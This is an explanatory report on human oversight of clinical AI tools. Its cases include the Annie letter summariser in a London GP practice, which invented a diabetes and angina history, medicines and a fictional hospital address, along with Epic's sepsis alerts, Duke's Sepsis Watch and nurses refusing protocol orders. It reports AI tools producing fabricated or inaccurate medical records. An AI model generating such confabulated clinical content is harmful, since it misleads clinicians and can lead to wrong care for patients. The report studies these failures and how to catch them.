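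Every physician made her own plan before seeing the AI's, so she had something to compare it with. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) gives some support for this order. Its physicians rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one, but they were more open to wrong suggestions that appeared early and with little help in interpreting them. But committing to a judgement first did not help in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues. Festor and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's dose first, so their results can't show whether planning first helped. A busy doctor may also skip making her own plan if the software doesn't require one.

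The simulation was harder than practice in one respect, because each physician made a single decision about each patient and then left the room. On a real unit, the physician or nurse could see the blood pressure climb and turn the drug down, so some of the errors physicians let through might not have lasted long.

Studies on working wards could answer some of these doubts. Veeva's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, a copy of a trial registry entry, describes a plan to run the AI Clinician in two NHS trusts in "shadow mode", where the doctors on duty don't see its advice, and later to show the advice to clinicians. This would give a better idea of how often the tool's advice is unsafe for current patients. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes a follow-up study in which the tool runs in real time and intensive care doctors evaluate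 it. Those doctors are senior registrars, fellows and consultants, so the study leaves out the most junior doctors. In the simulation, junior physicians asked for help most and gave way to the nurse.

### Nobody reported the tool

The experiment gave physicians no way to report the AI and included nobody responsible for the software, so stopping an overdose would not have corrected a real tool.

A hospital could have the software record every stop automatically, so doctors wouldn't have to fill in a form, and send the list to whoever runs the tool. If 1 in 100 recommendations were unsafe and doctors stopped advice at the rates seen in the experiment, the list would contain about 35 stops of safe advice for every stop of unsafe advice. If it included only cases where a senior doctor, stopping advice at the same rates, had independently decided to stop it too, the ratio would still be about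 12 to 1.

A short reason from the doctor, such as "too much noradrenaline for someone with leaking valves", would help more because the person responsible for the tool could test it on other patients. To write one, the doctor has to work out why the dose is wrong for this patient, but the eye-tracking gave no sign that physicians went back to the chart or the monitor to do that.

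## A false diabetes diagnosis in a London patient's record

Unlike the physicians in the intensive care simulation, staff at general practices (GP practices) in England's National Health Service (NHS) have people and systems for reporting a faulty tool. But in a London case from 2025, an AI error entered a patient's record even though the reviewer had noticed the error. Nolan (2025), who interviewed the patient and saw his records, gives the main account in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*.

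The patient, a healthy man in his mid-twenties, had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. At about the same time, a new entry appeared in his GP record, marked as generated by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that reads incoming letters and suggests a summary and clinical codes. These standard codes let software find every patient with a given condition.

The entry described chest pain and shortness of breath, probably from angina due to coronary artery disease, and type 2 diabetes diagnosed late the previous year. It also listed medicines and doses. None of this was true, and the entry didn't mention tonsillitis. The letter was supposedly from "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road, "Health City".

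Dr Matthew Noble, who spoke to Nolan for the NHS, said that a medical summariser (a member of staff who condenses letters for the record) had spotted the mistake and was working on a new version. The summariser then got distracted, he said, and "inadvertently saved the original version rather than the updated version".

The man later received an invitation to diabetic eye screening, which the NHS offers every year or two to people with diabetes. He worried briefly, then decided it was an administrative mistake. The next day he happened to have a routine blood test, and the nurse asked about his diabetes. He said he didn't have it, and they looked through his notes and found the AI summaries. He then requested his full record and traced the diagnosis to Annie's entry.

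Annie was presumably summarising the hospital's letter about tonsillitis, and the screening service presumably invited the patient because of the false entry. The invented address reads like part of a sample letter, so Annie may have been unable to read the real letter and produced a typical one instead. Anima did not answer Nolan's questions.

### Who could have caught it

| Step | Who could have caught the error | What they could see | What would have stopped it |
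|---|---|---|---|
| Annie drafts the summary | Nobody yet | Only the software had the draft | An automatic check that the hospital exists and that the letter mentions the diagnosis |
| The summariser reviews it | The summariser, who did | The draft and, presumably, the letter | Discarding the draft and starting again |
| The summariser saves it | The summariser | Two versions of one entry | Software that won't file a draft after someone has begun to correct it |
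| The entry sits in the record | Any doctor or nurse who opens the record | A diagnosis that other records contradicted | An alert when a new diabetes code has no blood test behind it |
| The invitation goes out | Screening staff | Probably just a name on a list of people with diabetes | A request to the practice to confirm each new name |
| The letter arrives | The patient | An invitation that made no sense to him | A call to the practice |
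| The blood test | The nurse, who did | The record and the patient together | The nurse's question exposed the error, but after the invitation |

The screening staff had the least chance of catching the error, because they had neither the letter nor the patient in front of them. Docman, a product similar to Anima's that is used in north London, transfers the codes staff add to a letter into the patient's clinical record, according to North Central London ICB, the local NHS planning board. If Anima's product works the same way, filing the summary could have been enough to put the man on a list of people with diabetes.

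The nurse could ask the patient only because the patient already had an appointment. An older patient with several conditions might have accepted the diagnosis, and a patient with no appointment might have thrown the letter away, leaving the false diagnoses in place. An NHS worker told Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients may not know anything is wrong.

Annie had also invented the medicines, so later readers would not have noticed a lack of treatment and questioned the false diabetes diagnosis. If the man had gone to an emergency department unable to speak, the staff could have read a consistent history of diabetes and heart disease.

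### Noticing the error and correcting it

The summariser detected the error and, according to Noble, had been writing a better version. This would count as a success in an experiment that measured detection rates, but the record ended up the same as if the summariser had approved the draft without reading it.

The earlier formula for faulty messages assumed that doctors correct every error they catch. Dropping that assumption gives:

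**Share of faulty summaries filed = (1 − detection rate) + (detection rate × share of caught errors filed anyway)**

Suppose a practice handles 10,000 letters a year and the tool gets 100 of the summaries seriously wrong. Staff notice 90 of these but save the wrong version of three, so 13 false summaries enter patient records, including ten that nobody noticed. These figures are invented, but they give a reason to doubt Noble's description of the incident as a "one-off". The practice could explain this case because the summariser had noticed the mistake. When a summariser overlooks a false summary, the practice may hear of it only if a patient complains.

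This error should also have been easy to notice. The summary gave the wrong illness for a young man and named a hospital in "Health City". If Annie had summarised the tonsillitis correctly and added only the diabetes, the summariser might well have missed it.

### Was it human error?

Noble called the incident "human error". He said that the practice made limited use of supervised AI and that Anima only suggests codes and a summary, which a person must review before filing. The NHS worker replied that such mistakes are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. The newsletter rationals, which later commented on the case, argues that human review works as a safeguard only while the reviewer has attention to spare.

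Both accounts can be true, because a person did save the wrong version. But "human error" describes only the last step, and it suggests the remedy is for staff to be more careful. In the example above, perfect concentration when saving would prevent three of the 13 false entries, while halving the tool's serious errors would prevent six or seven.

The design also determines how much damage a slip can do. Someone distracted while summarising a letter by hand leaves a blank or half-finished entry, which the next reader can see is incomplete. With Annie, the same distraction left a complete and plausible medical history. A design that lets staff file that draft by mistake is therefore hazardous even if the staff are competent.

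*Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), tells manufacturers to reduce risks through design first, then through other protective measures, and to treat warnings as the weakest option. The guidance covers tools that listen to speech, but the principle also applies to Annie. A box asking "Are you sure?" would be a weak fix because staff who process hundreds of letters would soon click through it. It would be better for the software to block access to the original draft once someone has edited it, or to require the user to mark each diagnosis as present in the letter, though the second measure would take longer.

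Anima's marketing gives an idea of the conditions in which staff review these summaries. *Process and action documents in half the time* says staff can save documents to the patient's record "with a click of a button". In a customer interview, Anima (2025) describes another practice where 900 to 1,000 documents were sometimes waiting, mostly because of staff sickness. That practice checked the AI's outputs against the source documents "to build trust", but checking needs to continue after staff trust the tool.

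The reviewer may also have little clinical training. According to Nolan, Annie was registered with the MHRA as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk category, and a clinician must review the output of such AI tools before it enters the record. Noble mentioned only a human reviewer, and medical summarisers are often administrative staff. At a third practice, in Northamptonshire, the lead clinical coder said in Anima's *Transforming Document Processing Workflows* (2025) that two coders handled all the documents for about 8,000 patients, and that the practice was training receptionists to process simpler ones, including letters from accident and emergency departments. A receptionist could see that a letter about tonsillitis doesn't mention diabetes, but might not realise that a summary had turned a suspected diagnosis into a confirmed one.

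### Who has to respond

The practice had to correct the patient's record and tell the screening service. Someone also had to find out whether Annie had generated false diagnoses for other patients, and prevent it from happening again. Two NHS standards are meant to make clear who is responsible for that work.

According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, DCB0129 applies to companies that make health software, and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it, including GP practices. Both must assess the risks to patients and keep managing them. The manufacturer appoints a clinical safety officer to oversee this work, and NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells adopting organisations to assign one too. Of the roles in the NHS, this officer is the closest to a named responder for a faulty AI tool.

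The officer works from a hazard log, a list of the ways the software could harm a patient. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers' logs to track each hazard's detection, evaluation, mitigation and monitoring. For Annie, one entry might be "user files uncorrected summary", with interruption as a cause and a false diagnosis as a possible result. After the incident, the practice's officer would raise the estimated likelihood, decide what to change, and tell the supplier's officer, who could change the software for every practice that uses it. Somebody has to control a logged hazard whether or not a person was at fault.

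The arrangement depends on the practice having a clinical safety officer with time for the job. In *Overview of developments in AI guidance for primary care*, Chueng passes on advice to GP practices adopting AI scribes. The first step is to appoint a lead and train them as a clinical safety officer "if not already", so some practices presumably start without one. Their local NHS board can help with the paperwork.

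The standards are also weaker than they sound. NHS England says that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, meaning take them into account, although the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* calls them legally required. Parliament has since created a stronger duty to comply, which is likely to apply to future versions. In an investigation of hospital prescribing software, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) found no national oversight or enforcement of compliance with digital safety standards. NHS England's focus groups in 2025 also said that compliance checks were insufficient and that the standards had gaps on AI.

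NHS organisations record safety concerns in their local incident systems, which feed the national Learn from Patient Safety Events service. They should also report concerns about a medical device to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme. Manufacturers have a separate duty to report serious incidents involving their devices, as the law firm Bird & Bird notes in *Ambient scribing in the NHS*.

It is less clear whether Annie's summaries belong in the Yellow Card scheme. Anima's public page about its Class I device describes an online system that asks patients about their symptoms and directs them to care. It doesn't mention summarising letters, so a summariser couldn't tell from the page whether the false diagnosis was a device problem. She could still report the error through the practice's incident system, which doesn't depend on the tool's legal status.

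It isn't publicly known whether anyone used these routes. The practice has not been named, and neither Noble's statement nor Nolan's report mentions an incident report, a Yellow Card or a change to a hazard log. They also don't mention whether the practice searched for other false summaries, whether the screening service removed the man from its list, or whether Anima changed how Annie saves drafts. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the error led to any improvement beyond this patient's record.

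### What changed in 2026

NHS England has since issued more guidance, mostly about ambient scribes rather than tools that summarise letters. *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, last edited in May 2026, makes users accountable for what enters the record. They must check the notes every time, soon enough for the check to be meaningful, and correct mistakes before the notes go into the record. The London summariser had tried to do this, so the rule would not have prevented the error.

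The guidance also suggests telling patients that the recording will be deleted once the clinician has checked the notes. This protects privacy, but it means later readers cannot check the notes against the recording. They can check a letter summariser's output, because the original letter normally stays on file.

The larger change was in which tools count as medical devices. The second version of NHS England's adoption guidance said that a product using generative AI to summarise would probably be one. On 29 July 2026, the MHRA decided that voice tools are not devices if they are intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A tool that also suggests diagnoses is a device, as is one that saves its notes without review and orders tests by itself. The MHRA's examples don't include a tool like Annie, which reads letters from elsewhere, but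 the same reasoning might put it outside device regulation as long as somebody reviews its output. Human review would then help exempt the tool from regulation and also be the main protection against its errors.

On the same day, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, told hospital and regional leaders to make sure that staff review every output, understand how to report incidents and know that the tools make mistakes. Leaders should also consider automation bias, and sign contracts that let them monitor performance when a supplier updates its AI model. The requirements are sensible, but the letter leaves each organisation to work out how busy staff will meet them.

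Doctors' groups objected. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) warned that regulators might treat similar products differently because of how companies market them. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports critics' concern that the decision relies on doctors to judge tools they have no training to assess.

In August, Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, warned that patients are often the ones who notice AI scribes' errors. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a patient whose test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had the condition. The London patient knew he didn't have diabetes, but few people could tell that a word was missing from a result like that.

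NHS England plans to publish example hazard logs during 2026 and 2027, according to its *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. Its consultation on revising DCB0129 and DCB0160 closed on 11 September 2026. HSSIB has begun a national investigation of AI scribes and expects to report in summer 2027, according to HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026). The investigation covers hospitals, so it will not examine how GP practices use AI to summarise letters from hospitals.

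## Alerts at the bedside: what nurses can override and who answers

The nurse who exposed the London patient's false diagnosis of diabetes had a definite statement to check, and the patient could tell her it was wrong. A risk alert is harder to check because it predicts what may happen in the next few hours and often comes without reasons. The nurse may also have to leave another patient to look into it. Depending on the hospital, she may be free to dismiss the alert, she may have to call a doctor, or a protocol may already have turned the alert into an order.

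### Epic's sepsis alert

Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first version in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases, a sensitivity of 33 percent. It flagged 18 percent of all patients, and about one in eight of those flagged had sepsis.

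Even correct alerts often came too late to affect treatment. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to look at about 38 flagged patients, including those without sepsis, to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

Epic had reported much better results, measured by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Random scoring would give 50 percent. Epic reported 76 to 83 percent, and the Michigan team found 63. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap in the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, so the model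 learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. Singh thought this definition was of little use to a hospital, though he did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. It beat the first version at every site, with an area under the curve of 82 to 92 percent. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

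The published rates make it possible to estimate what staff would see in every 1,000 hospital visits. MetroHealth, in the last column, is a hospital in Cleveland.

| Per 1,000 visits | First version, Michigan | Second version, Michigan | Second version, MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, flagged | 22 | 25 | 11 |
| Sepsis, missed | 44 | 16 | 7 |
| No sepsis, flagged | about 160 | about 160 | about 40 |

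The columns are only roughly comparable, because the two studies defined sepsis differently and the second set each site's threshold so that the model would catch 60 percent of cases. But they suggest that the improvement at Michigan was in missing fewer patients, and that nurses there would have had about as many false alarms as before.

The second version's figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable at that stage. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model flagged there from 60 percent to about 42 percent.

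The threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A patient with a score of 30 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory, so an agency nurse who knows the software from one hospital could easily misjudge it at the next. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*) that each organisation chooses its own threshold. If a ward gets too many alerts, people at the hospital can raise the threshold, but they will have to accept more missed cases or later warnings.

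Neither study tested whether patients did better with the alert. *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech*, an AJMC article by leaders of a programme that introduced the alert, reports that their team assigned about 600 patients to standard care with or without it. After five months, the team judged it unethical to withhold the alert from any emergency patient. The leaders are reporting on their own programme, but they give most of the credit to their work on each step of the sepsis response. A mediocre model may still help patients if the hospital has decided who will act on its alerts and how.

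### Too many alerts, or none

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when most alerts are false. How quickly it sets in probably depends on how many alerts a nurse has to answer, and studies that count patients rather than alerts can understate that number.

In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently at three hospitals around Boston. They counted six false alerts for every true one when they judged the model by each patient's highest score, and 24 when they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The same difference in counting may explain why a review, *Transforming sepsis management*, gives about 109 alerts per true case for the 2021 Michigan study, although one in eight flagged patients in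 that study had sepsis.

Suppose a nurse answers 20 alerts, each with a 4 percent chance of correctly flagging sepsis. If the alerts are independent, there is a 44 percent chance that she finds no sepsis. If each check takes five minutes, she will spend about two hours for each true case. She will learn from experience that ignoring an alert is nearly always harmless, but ignoring a correct one could harm a patient.

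The Boston hospitals had not trained the model on their own patients. Doing so would probably have improved it, but the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' 2026 study had done this and would still have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

To protect nurses' attention, hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues recommend this, although they note that it can't make the alerts more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the model's predictions became hardly better than chance, with an area under the curve of 53 percent. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay, and muting can then suppress the correct alert that would have followed.

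When the system misses a patient, nurses have no alert to question, and those who have come to rely on the alerts may be reassured when none comes. An emergency doctor at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina told researchers that at least two of his patients had gone to intensive care without any call from the hospital's sepsis programme. He knew about these misses only because he had treated the patients himself.

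Some of this silence is avoidable. When Epic's model has no blood count, the screen could show that there is no reliable score yet, so nobody mistakes a missing prediction for a low risk.

### The nurse who makes the call

*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff et al., 2020) reports that Duke's earlier alerts for deteriorating patients had caused significant alarm fatigue without improving outcomes. When the hospital launched its own sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, in November 2018, it therefore sent the alerts to the rapid response nurses, a small team that helps with deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, rather than to the busy emergency department staff.

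The nurse on duty had a tablet that listed every patient in the emergency department on cards coloured by level of risk. When the model classified a patient as high risk or as already meeting the criteria for sepsis, she read the chart and phoned the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge of the patient's care. If the doctor agreed that sepsis was likely, she checked that the tests and treatments happened on time. She could set aside patients who needed no further evaluation, but the doctor decided on treatment.

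An early version of the application let users hide a patient for 12 hours. The designers removed this option in the second version so that every patient stayed visible. Given the later findings on muting, that looks like a good decision, because a nurse could stop following up on a patient and still see them in the application.

For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors, starting four months after the launch. The nurses had worked out how to open the call. One nurse would introduce herself, give the patient's name and symptoms, mention a test or antibiotic the doctor had already ordered, and ask whether the doctor was thinking of sepsis. She included a detail from the chart to show she had looked at the case.

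Duke's clinical leaders had given up some ability to explain the model's predictions in exchange for accuracy, so the model gave a risk without a reason. The nurse looked for reasons herself and gave them to the doctor over the phone.

The model predicted sepsis within the next four hours, but in a bad case half that time passed before anyone who could treat the patient heard the warning. Nurses often waited for more information to appear in the record before they felt confident enough to call the doctor, and if the doctor was resuscitating someone, an hour or two could pass before they spoke.

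Doctors found the calls disruptive, especially when they learned nothing from them. One complained that whenever he ordered blood cultures, he got a Sepsis Watch call an hour later saying that the patient had tested positive for risk. The model took account of what clinicians did as well as the patient's condition, so a doctor who acted on his own suspicion could trigger an alert about it.

The process was weakest when the nurse and the doctor disagreed. One nurse had permission to call a named person, but little standing to insist. She told Sandhu that it would be hard to press an emergency doctor to start antibiotics, because the two teams didn't work together. "They don't know who we are, they don't really know what we do," she said. She thought it would be different if the nurses were physically in the department.

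Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), an ethnographic study of the programme, call the nurses' efforts "repair work". The system had disrupted the usual relations between nurses and doctors, and the nurses had to mend them for the technology to be of any use. Royer (2020), summarising the study for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, explains that the system reversed the normal hierarchy, since nurses were now ringing senior doctors about a diagnosis in patients the nurses had never seen. HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through* describes how the nurses timed calls to suit the doctors' schedules and sometimes saved up several patients for one call to seem less of a nuisance.

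When nurses saved up their calls, the doctors were easier to work with, but the first patient on the list waited longer. The work was also emotionally draining for the nurses. A hospital that budgets for the software and a training session will probably overlook this work and strain, since they aren't reflected in the tool's price or anyone's job description.

Managers at Duke told Elish and Watkins that Sepsis Watch had dramatically improved care. The researchers wondered how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from nurses who kept reminding doctors about sepsis. One doctor in Sandhu's study said he had become much more alert to sepsis because he imagined the team upstairs watching him and was waiting for their call, which suggests the nurses contributed. If the calls accounted for most of the improvement, a hospital that bought the model but had no nurses making those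 calls would benefit much less.

People close to the programme produced most of this evidence, so what they say about its difficulties is more convincing than their praise. Four of the 15 people Sandhu interviewed had helped to develop Sepsis Watch, and Elish also co-wrote the hospital team's own account. The model seems to perform well at other hospitals. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports an area under the curve of 91 to 96 percent at four community sites. The study doesn't show whether a smaller hospital could spare a nurse to make the calls.

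### Alerts sent straight to the ward

Kaiser Permanente, a large US health provider, also has a central team that monitors patients remotely, but bedside staff do more of the checking. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on the rapid response team at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, California, describes the arrangement in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026). He estimates that about half of the central team's alerts are false, but hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate each one, which takes nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk.

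Kaiser replied that the tools support clinicians, that care teams still make the decisions, and that it tests the systems rigorously and monitors them continuously. It gave no figure to compare with Mitchell's. Both accounts can be accurate, because a care team may be free to decide what to do about an alert but still have to spend time on it.

If Mitchell's numbers are right, Kaiser's alerts are far more precise than Epic's sepsis alerts, yet his colleagues still have trouble trusting them. This may be partly because a nurse who finds a stable patient can conclude that the alert was wrong, when its purpose was to warn her before the patient became unstable. A rapid response nurse at Duke said this was the point emergency doctors most often failed to grasp. It takes more than one check to tell whether such an alert was right, though a second check two hours later might be enough. Duke's application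 had a separate list for patients who needed this kind of monitoring.

UC Davis Health in California had the opposite problem, because its alerts gave nurses too little information to act on. In 2023 the hospital's bone marrow transplant unit introduced the BioButton, a small sensor worn on the chest that continuously tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse who had worked at UC Davis for 17 years, told Scientific American that the notifications reported changes in vital signs without specifics, and that she often investigated them and found nothing.

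Beebe also represented the California Nurses Association at the hospital. Before the launch, she used the union's contract to request a formal discussion with management. The nurses wanted to know how the sensor would perform on different body types and how quickly they would have to respond to an alert. Beebe says the managers had few clear answers. They told the nurses that the device could help detect hemorrhagic strokes (bleeding in the brain) early. She objected that the first signs of such a stroke are slurred speech, poor balance or difficulty waking, which the sensor did not measure, and that heart rate and breathing change late.

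The hospital stopped using the BioButton after about a year. Beebe says nurses were recognising the sickest patients' problems much faster than the device did. UC Davis said it had piloted the sensor alongside its existing monitors and decided not to adopt it because the alerts offered no clear advantage. As a union representative, Beebe has reasons to present this as a victory for nurses' judgement, but the hospital's explanation is close to hers.

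The pilot was a sound way to introduce the tool, because the nurses kept their usual monitoring and the hospital could compare the two. But it took a year to answer questions the nurses had asked before it began. UC Davis might have reached the same decision earlier if it had agreed with the nurses at the start on what the sensor must detect and how soon.

Suchi Saria, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, recommends that an alert identify the signals that triggered it. That would have let Beebe compare a reported change in breathing with the patient in front of her. It would be less useful for an alert triggered by dozens of small changes, because the list would take longer to read than the chart.

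### Refusing an order that began as an alert

In the same article, Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada, describes a colleague telling him to act on an alert. He was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure and the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he feared the fluid would end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused.

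A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital said it could not comment on a specific case, but that AI supports its care teams' judgement and does not supersede it.

The alert may have been correct. The article does not say whether the woman had sepsis, and a patient can have both sepsis and failing kidneys. Hart was objecting to the treatment that the protocol attached to the alert, so he needed permission to stop the fluids. A button for marking the alert as false would not have helped, because he had no reason to think it was false.

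| Alert | Who dealt with it first | What they had to do | Who settled a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis Watch, Duke | A rapid response nurse, from a distance | Read the chart and phone the doctor | The emergency doctor |
| Central monitoring, Kaiser | Bedside staff | Evaluate every alert | The care team, according to Kaiser |
| BioButton, UC Davis | The bedside nurse | Work out what had changed | Hospital leaders, who ended the pilot |
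| Sepsis flag, St. Rose | The charge nurse | Follow the protocol | A doctor who happened to overhear |

The table shows how differently hospitals treat similar-looking alerts. At Duke, a rapid response nurse, who also had urgent duties elsewhere in the hospital, decided whether an alert warranted a call, and the alert did not affect treatment until a doctor agreed. By Hart's account, the alert at St. Rose had become an order before anyone examined the patient. Hart had 14 years' experience when he told the story. A nurse in her first month might have noticed the catheter and still started the drip, much as some junior doctors in the intensive care simulation gave in when a colleague pressed them.

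Nurses who resist a tool also risk their reputation. Hart's objection came across as defiance, and Beebe felt that managers saw nurses who asked questions as hostile to technology. A nurse who ignores an alert and turns out to be wrong faces a greater risk, because the record will show that the system warned her. Some of Duke's doctors had the same worry at first and asked whether the calls were related to lawsuits.

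In a National Nurses United survey reported by Advisory Board (2024), 40 percent of nurses at facilities with automated predictions said they could not modify the scores to reflect their own judgement. These nurses may not be typical, since the union is far more hostile to AI than most American unions, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*. A hospital also has a good reason to stop staff from changing a score, because an edited score is no longer the model's prediction and can't be used to check how well the model performs. The hospital could leave the score unchanged and let nurses record their disagreement beside it.

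In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a November 2026 report from the AI Now Institute, Wells and Park treat this as part of a wider loss of control. They listed the AI tools a nurse meets in a working day, based on industry and news sources, workshop comments, and focus groups with nurses. They examined three products closely: a scheduling system, a patient-monitoring device and Epic's charting software. They left out older scores that add up points by fixed rules, because those do not learn from data.

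The report opens with a night shift worked by Susan, an invented nurse whose experiences combine those of real nurses. She deals with at least eight kinds of AI. While she is with one patient, a "virtual nurse" whose name and location she never learns interrupts and sends her to another who may fall. She has also spent the week looking unsuccessfully for someone who can override the scheduling system. The scheduling problem is more telling for oversight because Susan knows exactly what is wrong and wants to escalate it, but can't find anyone to respond.

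AI Now Institute openly criticizes the industry, and its *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* describes the research as "action-oriented" and concerned with worker dignity and democratic accountability as well as patient safety. Focus groups and a composite character can show what kinds of problems nurses meet, but not how common they are. Wells and Park also state that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible when one makes an error. Their sources are the National Nurses United survey and a February 2026 Scientific American article, apparently the one that tells Hart's and Beebe's stories. The claim may well be true, but it adds little independent evidence to those accounts.

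According to HIT Consultant (2026), the American Nurses Association says that nurses must be the final authority in all care decisions and that opaque "black box" systems are incompatible with professional accountability. This position does not bind hospitals. Taken literally, it would rule out Duke's Sepsis Watch, a black box that left the final decision to doctors, even though Duke gave its nurses a clearer role than any of the other hospitals described here. A narrower rule could require that a clinician who has examined the patient agree before any alert leads to treatment. That rule would have covered Hart's case without forbidding Duke's programme.

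Union contracts can bind a hospital, but the provision Beebe used gave nurses only a discussion before the tool arrived and left the decision with management. Hart had to refuse within minutes. A meeting months earlier would have protected him only if it had produced a rule about what a nurse may do when an alert doesn't fit the patient's condition. Staffing matters as much as any rule about AI, because a nurse with too many patients may have the right to question an alert but no time to examine the patient. The 15,000 New York City nurses who went on strike in January 2026 demanded safer staffing and workplace protections.

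A right to pause an order also carries a risk for the patient. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour of delay in treating sepsis to a 4 percent increase in mortality. If a nurse holds back fluids from a patient who needs them and the doctor takes an hour to come, the delay may cause the harm that the alert was meant to prevent. Hart's patient got a doctor quickly only because one was standing close enough to hear, so the hospital would have to pair the right to pause with a doctor who must come within minutes, day or night.

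## Reporting AI errors: what reaches a safety system

A doctor who reaches the bedside within minutes can decide what to do for one patient, but other hospitals using the same tool won't learn from the case unless someone reports it. In August, ECRI (2026), a US nonprofit that evaluates medical technology, invited clinicians across the country to report AI errors to its Problem Reporting Network. It said health care has no central system for tracking how often AI tools give wrong or misleading outputs, or how often those outputs reach a patient.

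### How ECRI handles a report

ECRI has run the network since 1972 as a free and confidential way to report problems with medical devices. Health professionals and the organisations they work for can now use it to report suspected AI errors in clinical or operational work. They only have to show that the AI may have contributed, not that it was at fault. They can also report near misses, which are errors caught before they reached or harmed a patient. A summariser who spotted and deleted a false diagnosis could still report it. ECRI doesn't mention patients in its invitation to report, even though the London patient helped expose the false diagnosis of diabetes in his own record.

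ECRI's clinical and engineering experts triage and investigate each report, then tell the sender what they found. According to ECRI's *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem*, if they believe a device is hazardous, they notify the manufacturer and encourage it to correct the problem. They also add the report to ECRI's databases and may publish an alert. ECRI sends its hazard reports to manufacturers, health care providers and regulators, with advice on reducing the risk.

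ECRI can't order a supplier to change its software, and its announcement sets no deadline for an investigation. A hospital that suspects that a tool is harming patients therefore needs someone on its own staff who can switch it off. ECRI also asks organisations to keep reporting through every other channel the rules require, so staff may have to report the same error two or three times.

### A survey of 124 people

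With the announcement, ECRI published a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31 percent had seen an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34 percent had not, and 35 percent were unsure. Nine percent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

The survey counted people rather than outputs, so these figures don't mean that AI tools are wrong 31 percent of the time. Suppose two hospitals each use an AI scribe for 100,000 notes a year, and it makes serious errors in 20 notes at one and 2,000 at the other. If each hospital's safety leader has heard of a single bad note, they will give the same answer. Respondents may also have mistaken some correct outputs for errors, and they couldn't report errors that nobody had noticed.

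The 35 percent who were unsure are more informative. If many of the people responsible for safety don't know whether they have seen a wrong output, a lack of reports of AI errors from their hospitals is weak evidence of how well the tools work.

### One report, from the ward to the regulator

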